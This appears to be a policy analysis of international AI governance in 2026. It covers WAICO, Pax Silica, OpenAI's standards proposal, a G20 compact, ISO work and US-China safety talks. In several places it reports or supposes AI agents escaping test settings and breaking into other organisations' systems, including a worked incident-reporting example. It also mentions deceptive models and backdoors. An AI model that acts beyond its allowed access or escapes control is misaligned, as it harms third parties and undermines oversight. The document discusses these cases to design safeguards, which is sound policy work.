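China's premier, Li Qiang, first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Eight more countries joined soon after the first 29 signed. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. None belongs to the G7 or the EU, and China is the only member with leading frontier developers.

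WAICO is formally open to any state, and its membership overlaps slightly with that of the Western groups, since Kenya belongs both to WAICO and to the network of safety institutes. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, and one of WAICO's three stated priorities is to support the UN's work on AI. However, China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a Caixin report, presents WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system. The other two priorities are to train people in developing countries and to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. Both are mainly about spreading the technology, and the matching service should help Chinese companies find customers.

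WAICO's role in standards is unclear. In November 2025 Xi Jinping said he hoped it would promote cooperation on governance rules and "technological standards", according to Fudan University. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards first among WAICO's functions. SESEC's list of WAICO's priorities does not mention standards, though WAICO's Council can set up working groups as it sees fit. Harmonising could mean just encouraging members to adopt the same ISO standards, which would help ISO rather than compete with it. If a working group wrote its own standard, WAICO's open membership would help that standard meet the openness principle in world trade law.

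The founding agreement says WAICO should help make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but none of these accounts mentions tests of frontier models, capability thresholds or incident reports. *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026), a feature on the Shanghai conference where Xi presented WAICO, describes it as a body to standardise AI rules around the world, a role that goes well beyond the published priorities.

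Training may be WAICO's most useful contribution to safety. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. New SC 42 projects depend on countries offering experts, and many developing countries have few to offer. If some of the places went to people learning to test models, more countries could take part in those projects, but there is no sign yet that this is planned.

### Pax Silica and the CSIS comparison

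Pax Silica grew from 11 signatories in December 2025 to 24 in June 2026, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), which summarised a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The group deals with access to technology and infrastructure much more than with rules for AI. China belongs to WAICO but not to Pax Silica, and Kazakhstan is the only country in both.

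According to CSIS, China invites other countries to help define the rules, while the United States offers them capital, infrastructure and a place in its supply chains. CSIS thinks this difference could give Beijing an institutional advantage.

WAICO could plausibly increase China's diplomatic influence, because it gives a say to governments without a frontier developer, and they may remember that China offered it. The advantage for frontier safety is small so far, because WAICO has no rules on severe risks for its members to discuss. China's developers also have a mixed safety record. CSIS found that only five of the ten Chinese frontier models released in 2026 came with published safety evaluations. The network of safety institutes is the better Western counterpart to WAICO on safety, and it has at least published guidance on testing.

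Pax Silica could still matter for safety through its influence over chips. AI safety tests lack the built-in enforcement of 5G standards, but countries that control the supply of advanced chips could enforce agreed tests by selling chips only to developers that pass them. Exame's summary gives no sign that the members have discussed this, and they would first need tests to agree on.

### What OpenAI wants to measure

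OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, calls on the United States to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI. It pays particular attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over more and more of the work of developing their successors. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, quotes the general aim, a common foundation for "capability measurement and evaluation, risk assessment, and safeguard sufficiency". The fullest account comes from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, who lists three subjects that the standards could cover:

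| Subject | What the standards could specify | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | How to measure progress towards it, and how much research inside a company is autonomous | TC260's third framework warns of the risk but sets no test |
| Human oversight | Which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review | TC260's third framework recommends human approval for an agent's high-risk operations |
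| Incidents | How to classify, track and report them, with common levels of severity | The EU Code sets reporting deadlines; SC 42 has a project on incident reporting |

Incident reporting is probably the easiest of these to standardise, because governments can agree on what to report without agreeing on how much risk to accept. An OpenAI official told Curi (2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*) that the company wants standards for incidents in test settings as well as in the real world. The Hugging Face break-in involved both, since it began in a test and damaged another company. OpenAI also proposes secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other about vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

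Self-improvement is harder to test for, partly because companies define it differently. Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'* cites an Associated Press report that some companies use the term for any feedback from AI on improving a model, while others mean a fully autonomous process. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that developers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. Two companies could therefore describe the same amount of automation very differently. A committee would have to agree on a definition before it could write a test, and would then need developers to reveal how they organise their research.

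Constantin quotes OpenAI's assurance that the standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". National governments would decide whether to put them into law. This resembles the approach that 3GPP's rule on regional regulations suggests for AI, in which countries share a test but each country sets its own limits. It also suits OpenAI, which would avoid a new international approval process for its models.

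But other parts of OpenAI's position go further. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company wants agreed baselines, a kind of minimum requirement, for how rigorous safeguards should be. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A standard for making that decision would need thresholds, which are the part that governments and companies find hardest to accept.

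OpenAI is also pursuing standards outside government. The policy statement promises to work voluntarily with other frontier developers "with or without government support". OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes cooperation with the Appia Foundation to make safety practices work across organisations and jurisdictions. Developers could draft a test quickly this way, but they would be writing the rules for their own products.

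### Who would do the work, and whether China could join

OpenAI suggests using the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Standards would be set through CAISI (the American testing centre) and national industry bodies. The list of institutes does not include CnAISDA, China's counterpart.

In May, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Claims Journal's version of the story, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), compares the idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency and quotes Lehane more cautiously, as saying China could "potentially participate". If the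 September plan went ahead with the listed institutes, China might be able to join only after others had chosen the measurements.

The precedents OpenAI cites support including China earlier. The company describes aviation and financial stability as fields in which countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. China belongs to both fields' main international bodies, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Stability Board.

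OpenAI argues that common standards would improve safety by preventing fragmented national rules, solving collective action problems and helping countries with less technical capacity. Standards that leave out Chinese developers do not solve the collective action problem, in which each developer might accept a limit if its competitors did too, but none wants to go first.

Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reports OpenAI's view that the United States is "well positioned to lead" because of its advanced AI industry and its place in global networks such as finance, trade and defence. OpenAI adds that failing to lead may weaken the existing networks of the United States and its allies.

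These arguments fit together if leading means organising the work. The United States has the most advanced models and many of the people who know how to test them, so a standard written without it would probably be worse. The arguments conflict when leadership itself becomes the goal, because a framework meant to strengthen America's alliances gains nothing from Chinese participation. Beijing would also notice that Washington uses its position in finance and trade to enforce sanctions and export controls. Yildirim asks whether China would trust the United States to define global standards. The choice of CAISI makes such trust less likely, since its mandate includes American dominance of AI standards. OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular countries, but a centre with that mandate would find this hard to guarantee.

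### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, based on four guardrails:

- People can direct AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
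- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham linked the plan to recursive self-improvement and to research by Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can finish without help doubles every eight months, and by February had shortened that estimate to less than five months.

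The G20's advantage is that it includes five of WAICO's founders (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) and every member of the G7. China might be able to accept much of the text, since TC260's third framework already calls for human intervention and third-party checks. But the G20 works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could insist on weaker wording. Independent checks look like the guardrail most likely to be weakened, because Chinese state media have attacked the campaign that included embedded evaluators, and American testing is voluntary.

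Even a strong compact would be a statement of principles, so someone would still have to decide how experts check a developer's work and what counts as a failure. The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009 to meet a similar need after the financial crisis. Burnham has offered other countries access to the AI Security Institute's expertise, which could help them with testing. ITPro does not mention a plan for a new technical body or for work with ISO.

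### What ISO and the IEC still do

Unlike the newer efforts, ISO and the IEC have a working procedure in which the American and Chinese national bodies comment and vote on the same text. China is keen to show how much it contributes to that system. On 24 November 2026 its market regulator said China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational and common standards and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

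Xinhua does not define "led". In ISO and IEC work, it could mean that China proposed the project, supplied the project leader or provided most of the text. The total might also include unfinished drafts. A project leader organises the drafting but cannot decide the result, because the text must pass the ballots. A Chinese-led standard may therefore contain much that other countries wanted.

In December 2025 SESEC credited Chinese experts with leading 11 SC 42 standards, six published and five still in progress. The regulator's count of 29 foundational standards is nearly three times as high. New projects may explain some of the difference, but the regulator's count probably also includes work in other committees or at the ITU. Xinhua's report does not name the standards bodies, so readers cannot use it to reconcile the two figures.

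The number of safety standards is unknown too. The 49 sector standards are mostly about applying AI, though some may cover the safety of a product or factory. Xinhua lists "security and trustworthiness" as one area of the 29 foundational standards, alongside data governance and human-computer interaction, but doesn't say how many standards it includes. Of the 11 SC 42 projects that SESEC counted, two concerned risk, and neither is known to include a test for weapons misuse or cyberattack. The same share of the 29 foundational standards would be about five, but there is no particular reason to expect the shares to match.

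One of those projects seems to be the guideline on generative AI risks that the regulator singled out in November. Xinhua says China developed it jointly with several other countries in response to problems such as deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the model, for example through its training data. The description matches ISO/IEC TS 25568, the SC 42 project that China leads.

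The guideline's status in November 2026 is unclear. Xinhua writes that the countries "jointly developed" it, as if it were finished, but also calls it the world's first "international standards proposal" on governing generative AI. A proposal is the first formal stage in ISO, and SC 42 had passed that stage by December 2025, when a draft existed. Xinhua does not say that ISO and the IEC have published the text, or what stage it has reached, so it is safest to treat the guideline as unfinished. The "TS" in its number means that SC 42 plans a Technical Specification, which carries less weight than a full international standard.

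The guideline is still useful evidence about rivalry, because China brought a safety-related subject to a committee that includes the United States, and other countries joined the work. Deepfakes and poisoning are narrower risks than loss of control and autonomous cyberattack, which TC260's third framework covers. If the final guideline leaves those out, China will have written more about severe risks in its domestic documents than in its proposals to SC 42.

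### The case for contesting these forums

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Washington should take part in multilateral work on AI and shape it, rather than reject it as a restriction on American sovereignty. They see three ways for Chinese rules to spread:

1. **Standards bodies.** China reported filing 505 proposals with ISO and the IEC in 2025, many of them related to AI and the internet. It also sought to lead work on 285 international standards.
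2. **Agreements with other countries.** In September 2025, for example, China and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN agreed to launch an AI safety network the following year.
3. **Infrastructure.** Chinese companies have invested or contracted more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, and can supply their own rules and practices with the equipment.

Wong and Fedasiuk worry that these rules carry the Communist Party's political preferences. TC260's requirements affect what data a Chinese model learns from, so the model may repeat official positions on Taiwan even after a user removes its filters. They also expect the spread of Chinese rules to help Chinese exporters and raise costs for American companies. They concede that much of China's activity may be for show and that its proposals may be meant to increase the number it has submitted, but think Beijing would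 gain diplomatically anyway.

The case against American absence from AI-governance meetings is persuasive, because American officials cannot improve a safety text in a meeting they don't attend. An American scholar quoted in *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* said after the Shanghai conference that the United States had "completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China".

The argument about standards bodies is weaker. A count of proposals, like the document counts at 3GPP, does not show how many were accepted. A rule on "socialist core values" also seems unlikely to pass an ISO ballot, where a minority of the votes can block a text. Wong and Fedasiuk themselves consider infrastructure the most important channel, and a stronger American delegation in SC 42 would have little effect on it, because a government that buys a complete Chinese system gets that system's settings without waiting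 for an international standard.

### The case against treating safety as a contest

Critics of the competitive approach worry that officials will judge safety proposals by who made them, though they do not necessarily want the United States to stay away. Sheehan and Feldgoise's warning about American overreaction reflects a similar concern. In a related criticism, the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, accused OpenAI of praising freedom and innovation in an earlier statement while arguing for market restrictions and protectionism. That criticism was about DeepSeek and trade rather than standards bodies, but a company that sells AI could also use a safety standard to restrict the market.

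A panel in Washington in April 2026 shows how this politicisation can happen. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion of AI safety that included two Chinese experts by video link and the American physicist Max Tegmark. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners to "tell the United States how to regulate AI". Wong and Fedasiuk cite the panel as part of China's "offensive", because the Chinese experts take part in Beijing's governance efforts and praised its contributions to safety.

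They may be right that Beijing benefited from the publicity, but the experts' advice on safety could still be sound. American researchers who see such a panel treated as a hostile act also have a reason to avoid the next one. If they did, there would be less of the contact between experts that safety standards need, even if both countries kept their seats in SC 42.

The generative AI guideline would be a good test of the two approaches. American delegates could try to add weapons misuse and autonomous cyberattack to its list of risks, using evidence from CAISI's evaluations. That would reduce China's control over the text and make it more useful for safety. If the delegates opposed the guideline mainly because China leads it, SC 42 could lose one of its few projects on AI risk.

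## 2026: Talks between the United States and China on AI safety

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. Unlike China's new AI organisation and the network of safety institutes, these talks include both of the countries with the leading developers. But as far as public accounts show, the two governments have not yet discussed a technical standard or a common test.

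### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The clearest results of the Beijing summit were two bodies to manage trade and investment. Sometime before September, the two sides also discussed telling each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026), a Hungarian report, adds that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stressed the need for more transparency between the two leading AI powers.

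The two teams discussed AI again during trade consultations just before Xi's visit to Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Because the AI talks are linked to trade, they involve senior officials who have a reason to keep meeting. But a trade dispute could also interrupt the talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

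At the Washington summit, the governments set up the dialogue and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November, according to the fact sheet.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington moved to tighten its restrictions on advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures but still promised more cooperation on AI, and that neither side announced a major breakthrough. It is unclear whether AI officials held a separate working session that month. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

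### Two accounts of the same agreements

The governments describe the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same words, but differ on other points:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Incidents | A channel between the two governments | The same |
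| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects" the American wording |
| Human control, November | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | AI stays under human control |

The Chinese entries on the dialogue come from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* is the source for the foreign ministry's careful reply about the new term. The disagreement over the name is mostly harmless, since each government can use its own term.

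The difference between the two governments' accounts of human control could matter more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi's wording covers civilian AI as well, but it is vaguer and doesn't mention the armed forces. The two governments may have agreed to the same thing in private, but an American official could not prove it from the Chinese statement.

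The two sides also disagree about rules for AI. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI. In Shenzhen, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). An American official who proposed a voluntary technical standard to China would have to explain to Trump that it is not regulation.

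### Testing is on the agenda, standards are not

Bessent came closest to discussing standards in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also wanted to discuss how to keep human judgment in charge of the technology.

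Exchanging best practices requires much less than agreeing on a standard, because each side could describe its own method without changing anything. For a common test, the two sides would have to agree on what to measure, how many attempts to allow and how to report the score, and then run the test on their own models. The exchange could be a first step towards that, because officials can't compare methods they have never seen. But the White House has kept its testing framework secret from the American public, so it may not have much to show a Chinese delegation.

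At the start of December 2026, the two governments had a dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel. Neither the fact sheet's passage on the channel nor Xinhua's report defines an incident, names the offices that would send and receive warnings, or gives a time limit.

### What rivals can share without helping each other

Governments have reasons to be careful about what they discuss. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine four dangers of working with a rival on AI safety. Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then rate four areas of work against each danger:

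| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (written procedures and standards) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (checking claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations (testing models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
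| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification may be the areas best suited to cooperation, though they do not advise against cooperating on the other two. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they do not weigh the benefits of each area.

**Protocols** do well because they record what both sides already know. ISO's security requirements for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, are a precedent. Countries share the requirements but build and guard their own modules, and the study suggests that a standard for protecting model weights could work the same way. According to the study, the main danger is that governments and companies can use standards to favour themselves, and that a politicised committee may do worse science.

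**Verification** would let one side check the other's claim while learning little else. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over one another's territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much the flights could reveal. An AI agreement might similarly let each side check how much computing power a developer used, but not what it trained. However, an inspector in a data centre would still see some of its security arrangements, and methods that use the chips themselves for checking are at an early stage.

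**Evaluations** are riskier because a good test for a dangerous ability can help someone build that ability into a model. To find a model's upper limit, testers look for ways to improve its performance, and developers can use the same methods in their products. For instance, asking a model to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers, and some developers now build the instruction into their reasoning models. Tests for weapons-related abilities also contain specialist knowledge. The study therefore suggests working on less sensitive problems first, such as detecting whether a model saw the test questions during training.

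These ratings are less encouraging for frontier AI safety standards than they look. The hypothetical cyberattack standard described earlier is a protocol, but it includes an evaluation. The definitions, the duty to test, the report format and perhaps the rule for retesting are low-risk, while the test tasks and the methods for drawing out a model's full ability are riskier. Rivals that shared only the low-risk parts could end up with a standard like ISO/IEC 42001, which both countries have already adopted and which leaves the test to the developer.

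Tests for loss of control may be an exception. A tester who checks whether an agent obeys a shutdown command doesn't need to know about pathogens or the country's power grid. The two governments could probably work together on such a test with less danger than on one for weapons, although methods for exposing a deceptive model might still be sensitive.

### Where the two countries' documents overlap

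*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared what each country says it wants in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and graded the overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on the need to tell users how a system works. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations and adversarial testing, and weak on risk assessments and the disclosure of information.

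American and Chinese approaches to dangerous capabilities overlap moderately but differ in practice. American documents focused on how much a model would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet. A Chinese test from the same period classed hazardous chemicals as prohibited content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American approach needs an experiment with people or a careful substitute for one, while the Chinese test can rely on counting bad answers.

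Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss national security directly, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep model weights from criminals and terrorists. They suggest that ISO or a new forum hold separate talks on technical standards, limited to commercial product safety. This division is cautious, but it would keep most severe-risk tests out of the standards bodies. A threshold for cyberattack capabilities could then become an international standard only if the governments first agreed on it in their own talks and later passed it to a standards body.

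The study is also partly out of date. It uses documents collected in April 2024 and relies heavily on President Biden's AI order, which Trump has since revoked. It found that loss of control was a much more common subject in American documents than in Chinese ones, but China's 2026 safety framework covers it in detail. Saad Siddiqui is a joint lead author of both studies, so they are not fully independent support for cooperation.

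### A worked example: one form for AI incidents

The incident channel offers a practical place to start on standards, because a warning is only useful if the other side understands it. Bucknall and colleagues write that a reporting protocol would have to specify which incidents count, how large they must be, what to report and to whom. Suppose the two governments agreed on this scale:

| Level | What happened | Who must be told |
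|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model breaks a rule inside a sealed test | Nobody outside the developer |
| 2 | It gets out of the test but does no known damage | The developer's own government |
| 3 | It breaks into another organisation's systems | The other government too, if its country may be affected |
| 4 | It threatens critical services, or a copy runs beyond anyone's control | The other government, immediately |

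The scale covers a model's actions and deliberately excludes the content of its output. China's 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies also have four tiers, but they include harmful content. If the shared scale included it, Beijing could report a chatbot's answer about Taiwan, and the channel would soon fill with political complaints.

Now suppose an American developer's unreleased agent leaves a test and breaks into the servers of a shipping company whose software also runs in Chinese ports. That is level 3. Washington would fill in a form like this:

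| Part of the report | What it gives away | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Level, time, and whether the incident is over | An American developer lost control of a model | The developer's name |
| What the agent did | Roughly how capable the unreleased model is | Its weights, training and test scores |
| Which software is affected | A weakness that China could exploit elsewhere | The exact flaw, until the supplier fixes it |
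| How to recognise the intrusion | Some of what American defenders look for | Their monitoring tools |
| What stopped it | Which kind of safeguard worked | How the safeguard is built |

China would get enough information to check its ports. It would also learn that an American company has a model with this ability, which may be the most sensitive fact in the report. Leaving out the developer's name would help only a little, since few companies could have built such a model.

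If a Chinese developer's agent caused the same incident, Beijing would reveal the same kinds of facts. It would also have to get the details from the company quickly and admit the failure to a rival. American officials would gain rare information about an unreleased Chinese model, which they can't otherwise test. Washington would probably carry more of the burden, however. American models have been about eight months ahead on the measure used by CAISI, the American testing centre, so Washington would usually be the first to reveal each new ability.

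The governments could build on SC 42's project on incident reporting, the EU Code of Practice and OpenAI's proposal for global standards. If SC 42 wrote the definitions and the form, the governments would only need to decide which levels trigger a call. That would also let other countries use the form.

### "Chinese commitments cannot be verified"

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, objects that the United States could not verify China's commitments. If both countries promised to withhold any model that reached some threshold, an American company might comply while a Chinese laboratory hid its result and released its model anyway. The United States would then have slowed its own developers without making AI safer.

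The objection is strong for thresholds, because nobody outside a laboratory can see which models it has trained but not released. The tools that might change this are immature. The objection also applies to American promises. Testing in the United States is voluntary, and a Chinese official cannot check whether a company took part or what the testers found.

It is weaker for standards that pay off even if the rival cheats. Let *b* be what a country gains from following a standard itself, *r* what it gains if its rival also follows it, and *c* the cost of following it. There are two cases in which both countries are better off if both follow the standard:

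- If *b* > *c*, each country should follow it whatever the other does. Verification is useful but not essential.
- If *b* < *c* < *b* + *r*, each country would like the other to follow the standard while it does not. Without verification, the agreement will probably fail.

Protecting model weights is mostly in the first group, because a developer wants to keep thieves out whether or not its competitors do. Better methods for checking that a test is reliable are also mostly in that group. A costly pause at a capability threshold is usually in the second group, since much of the benefit goes to other people. A standard can move between groups. If a model is likely to damage its developer's own country first, pausing may be worthwhile even if the rival does not.

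The United States acted on this logic in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the designs were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, whether or not the United States trusted Soviet intentions.

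Governments have mixed incentives to warn each other about AI incidents. The country that sends a warning is embarrassed and gives away information, while the other country gets most of the protection. A government might therefore keep quiet about an escaped AI agent that nobody abroad has noticed. But if the agent is already inside the rival's port software, silence could make an accident look like an attack, which gives the government a reason to warn its rival. Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The channel should therefore work best for incidents that the other side would discover anyway, and worst for early signs of trouble inside a laboratory.

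American testers can also check some Chinese claims without China's help. When a developer releases a model's weights, testers can download the model and repeat the reported safety tests, as CAISI did with models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. These tests come too late to prevent the release, but they would show which developers report their results honestly.

### Did the American lead make the talks possible?

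Bessent has claimed that the talks are possible because the United States is ahead in AI. If he is right, this is an argument for competition, since a country that had not competed would have had less bargaining power.

The claim has some support. A government whose rival has stronger models has more to fear from them and more to gain from an early warning. China's security minister wrote in September that American models could endanger Chinese critical infrastructure. A country that is ahead also risks less by sharing safety technology, as the United States did with the locks on its nuclear weapons.

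Two developments in 2026 fit the timing of the talks better than the American lead does. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, and the two presidents were meeting every few months to protect a trade truce. The two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American lead has been fairly steady on CAISI's measure, so it can't explain why the dialogue began under Biden and took a new form under Trump two years later. Nobody outside the talks can say how much the break-in and the presidents' meetings each mattered.

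The wish to stay ahead may also limit what the talks can produce. The Straits Times reports that, at the time of the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A government with that aim can accept a warning system, which places little burden on its developers. It has more reason to refuse a threshold that might stop its best model. Nor does China have any reason to accept a threshold that would keep it in second place.

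Even if Bessent is right, his claim is about the American lead in AI models, not competition over standards. The United States could keep that lead through research and chip controls while its experts worked with Chinese colleagues in SC 42. A larger American share of committee posts, or a standard written without China, would not have given Beijing more reason to talk.
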